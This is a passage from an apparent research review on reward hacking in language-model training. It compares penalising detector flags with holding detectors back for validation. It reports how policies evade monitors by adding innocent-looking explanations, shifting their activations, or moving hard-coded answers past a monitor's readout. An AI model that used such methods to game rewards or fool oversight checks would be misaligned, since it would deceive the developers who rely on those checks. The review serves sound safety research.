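Ward and colleagues tried both penalising flagged outputs and removing them from training in six simpler tasks. Both methods left a policy that hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks and monitors for which penalties fail in this way, so their results do not show how often this happens in practice.

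Even a detector that catches an exploit every time can fail to deter it if the penalty is too small. Jiang and colleagues trained a coding policy on the reward

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A shortcut that passes and gets the maximum ψ earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure that the detector scores at zero earns 0. With λ below 1, the detected shortcut still pays better. In their runs, shortcuts made up 82% of passing programs with no penalty, 81% with λ at 0.5, 30% at 1, and 1% to 5% at 2 or 10.

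The same arithmetic applies to the 20% format penalty. The penalty outweighs the gain from an exploit only if the exploit raises the score by less than a quarter. A bulleted answer that scores 8.2 drops to about 6.6 when flagged. That is lower than the 7.0 a plain version would have earned, but higher than the 6 an honest answer would have earned.

### Models with information about the detector

Akter and colleagues ran evasion tests in which models with information about EST tried to avoid its flags. These tests give some idea of how the detectors perform under this pressure.

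The full ensemble's precision of 78.1% under evasion is not comparable with the 74.2% without evasion, because only the system tested under evasion includes a judge with a hardened prompt. A fairer baseline is EST with the hardened judge when no model is trying to evade it. The last column of this table shows what precision would be if 17% of outputs in every test were gaming.

| Test | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 17% gaming |
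|---|---|---|---|---|
| EST system, no evasion | 74.2% | 78.6% | 5.1% | 76% |
| EST system, evasion | 65.9% | 68.7% | 12.3% | 54% |
| With hardened judge, no evasion | 78.9% | 79.1% | about 4.4% | 79% |
| With hardened judge, evasion | 78.1% | 74.3% | 6.8% | 69% |

The 4.4% is calculated from the other figures. In the reported numbers, evasion lowers the larger system's recall by 4.8 points and barely reduces its precision. However, gaming was more common in the evasion tests, at about 25% of outputs, and this raises precision. If the share of gamed outputs is held constant, precision falls by about 10 points for the larger system and 22 for the smaller one. The larger system still seems more robust, but evasion harms the performance of both more than the paper's comparison suggests.

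These tests also provide little evidence about a long training run in which the detectors' flags affect the reward at every checkpoint. That would require measuring EST's recall at the end of the corrected runs, but Akter and colleagues report only the win-rate and the correlation.

### Blocking one pattern at a time

A developer can find the pattern that a policy is exploiting and block it with a rule, instead of penalising whatever a detector flags. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four of their training runs and automatically rejecting one worthless pattern in each. Before training, they recorded which pattern they expected the policy to exploit first, based on exposure (how often the policy produces a pattern, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it). The prediction was right in three of the four runs. Predicting the pattern that the judge accepted most often would have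 been wrong in all four.

In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge was most likely to accept. The policy still exploited the same pattern as before, because it would have exploited that one first even without the block. An auditor who examined only the judge would therefore have fixed its most obvious flaw without affecting the exploitation.

In the other two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had first exploited, and the policy moved to another one. Each run had 300 steps, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one and 20 steps later in the other. In the first run, the new pattern was the one with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the second, they expected the policy to exploit a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of all the policy's answers, so the notice had almost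 no advantage over an average answer and never spread. The policy exploited a claim of authority instead.

The short delays fit the timing results. On Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve, a pattern with an exposure of 4 takes hold at about step 68, and one with an exposure of 3 at about step 91, so blocking the first delays exploitation by only about 23 steps if the second is available. To prevent exploitation throughout a run, a developer would have to block every pattern with enough exposure (above about 1.9 in this set-up) and then measure again. However, four runs are not much evidence.

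Blocking one exploit can help another spread. While a policy uses one exploit in most of its attempts, the average reward is high, so a different exploit gains little by comparison. Ward and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the unflagged hacks did not emerge in runs where the policy could still use the flagged kind. Penalising the common exploit lowers the average reward, which makes the other exploit more advantageous.

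Making the judge harder to fool can close several loopholes at once, without having to recognise each exploit separately. In Akter and colleagues' experiments, hardening the judge's prompt reduced gaming from 19.2% to 12.4% of outputs, but most of the gaming remained.

### The case for training on a detector

Detector penalties sometimes work very well. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the strong penalties raised honest passing programs from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Their activation detector also continued to recognise shortcuts as the policy changed. A developer who used this detector only for measurement would have learned that most passing programs were cheating, but would still have needed another way to stop the cheating.

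Wong and colleagues studied what makes a detector suitable for correcting training. They created artificial monitors by taking correct labels and flipping some at random. Artificial monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. A policy can learn which kinds of cheating a real monitor tends to miss, but random errors have no pattern for it to learn.

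A detector's random misses lower the average penalty for hacking, but often not by enough to make hacking worthwhile. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, a program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the detector flagged it. With 90% of hacks flagged, a hack earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while honest attempts averaged about 1.25, even though most failed the tests.

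The real monitors did much worse. A language-model judge lost 43% of its accuracy during training, as the policy increasingly followed its code with explanations that made its hacks look innocent. These explanations appeared in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with one. Four judges performed similarly on a test before training, but the more capable ones held up better when Wong and colleagues trained the policy against them.

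Wong and colleagues then improved the set-up by using easier problems and a lower threshold for flags. They also used a more capable model for the language-model monitor, and dropped the outputs that the activation monitor flagged instead of penalising them. In a medical chat task, these changes reduced how often the policy agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses to the level of a policy trained without that loophole. In a biography-writing task, the improved language-model monitor cut hallucination by 86 points, but an activation monitor cut it by only 9. Wong and colleagues recommend these changes for other training runs, but note that no method eliminated hacking without reducing performance somewhat.

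### The case for holding one back

Training a policy against a detector makes the detector less useful for measurement. The Alignment Forum essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with Bob, who is looking for a French speaker. If Bob asks strangers to translate a phrase into French, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If he first puts up a poster offering a million pounds to anyone who can say the phrase in French, anyone can look up the translation, and he learns little from a correct answer. Similarly, a policy trained to avoid a detector's flags may pass whether or not it is honest.

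The benefit of holding a detector back depends on how good it is and how often training produces honest policies. Suppose honest policies are twice as likely to pass as dishonest ones. If half of all training runs produce honest policies, a pass raises the chance of honesty from 50% to 67%. The essay acknowledges that if only 1% do, a pass raises the chance to just 2%. In that case the developer needs a better training method, and a held-back detector will mainly show that the current one is failing.

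Zhou and Tao (2026) show in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that a detector's score after training can be a poor measure of how often a policy hacks. Their monitors cut off a policy's reasoning early, sampled answers from that point, and reduced the reward if those answers already matched the final one, because a policy that hard-codes an answer can settle on it almost immediately. All six runs with these monitors ended with a median score of zero, the best possible. But hacks made up 9% to 16% of outputs in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three, a difference that only test cases kept out of training revealed. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed. In the runs with more hacking, the policies had learned to begin with generic planning, which moved the hard-coded answer past the point where the monitor looked.

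*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, objects to treating this as a choice between two separate kinds of detector. Ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of good behaviour, some more useful in training and others better kept in reserve. The choice of which measures to leave out of training affects both how well a developer can measure the result and how much retraining costs. On this view, the practical problem is deciding which detectors to reserve.

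A reserved detector is useful only if it still works after the policy has learned to avoid the others. Two of the 2026 experiments tested this, with different results. Jiang and colleagues penalized the policy using a detector based on the words in a program. The detector's AUROC on passing programs fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually scored shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work, and shortcuts returned to 46% of passing programs in training. Their activation detector, which was not used in that run, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. But when Wong and colleagues trained a policy against one language-model judge, three other judges not used in training also lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy.

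The likely reason is how often the detectors miss the same cases. The activation detector and the word detector used different evidence, but all four judges read the same code with the same prompt, so an explanation that led one to miss cheating could lead the rest to miss it too. A second language model is therefore a poor choice for the reserve if the first is part of the reward. Hidden tests or human ratings are better because they measure the work itself rather than signs of cheating.

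How the penalty is applied in training also affects whether monitors can still detect hacking. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) found that activation monitors used only to adjust the reward still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacking responses after training. When the training loss included the monitor's score, the same kinds of monitor flagged none of those responses. A loss penalty lets training adjust the activations directly to lower the score. However, Wong and colleagues found that policies could also learn to shift their activations under ordinary reward penalties. Dropping flagged outputs prevented these shifts, but some policies still learned hacks that the monitor had missed from the start.

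Ward and colleagues propose a way to use a monitor in training without putting it in the reward. They add two sets of new neurons to the model. Outputs that the monitor flags update only the first set, other outputs update both, and the developer deletes the first set after training. Avoiding the monitor does not increase the reward, so training should not favour hacks that the monitor misses. In the number puzzle, the policy used the flagged hack in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the deletion, it almost never hacked in any way, and its success rate on puzzles where hacking was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The method often gave worse performance on the intended task than a penalty did, and it fails if the deleted neurons do not also contain what the model learned from unflagged hacks. In reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues have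 tested it only with simple rule-based monitors.

A developer can also make a reserved detector less reliable without adding it to the reward. Rejecting a finished policy and starting again with a new seed does little harm, because the next policy learns nothing from the detector's result. But a developer who changes the prompts, data or penalties after every failure until the detector stops firing is slowly training against it. Gallego's limit on reused tests also applies here, since each result that shapes the next run passes on some information about what the detector misses.
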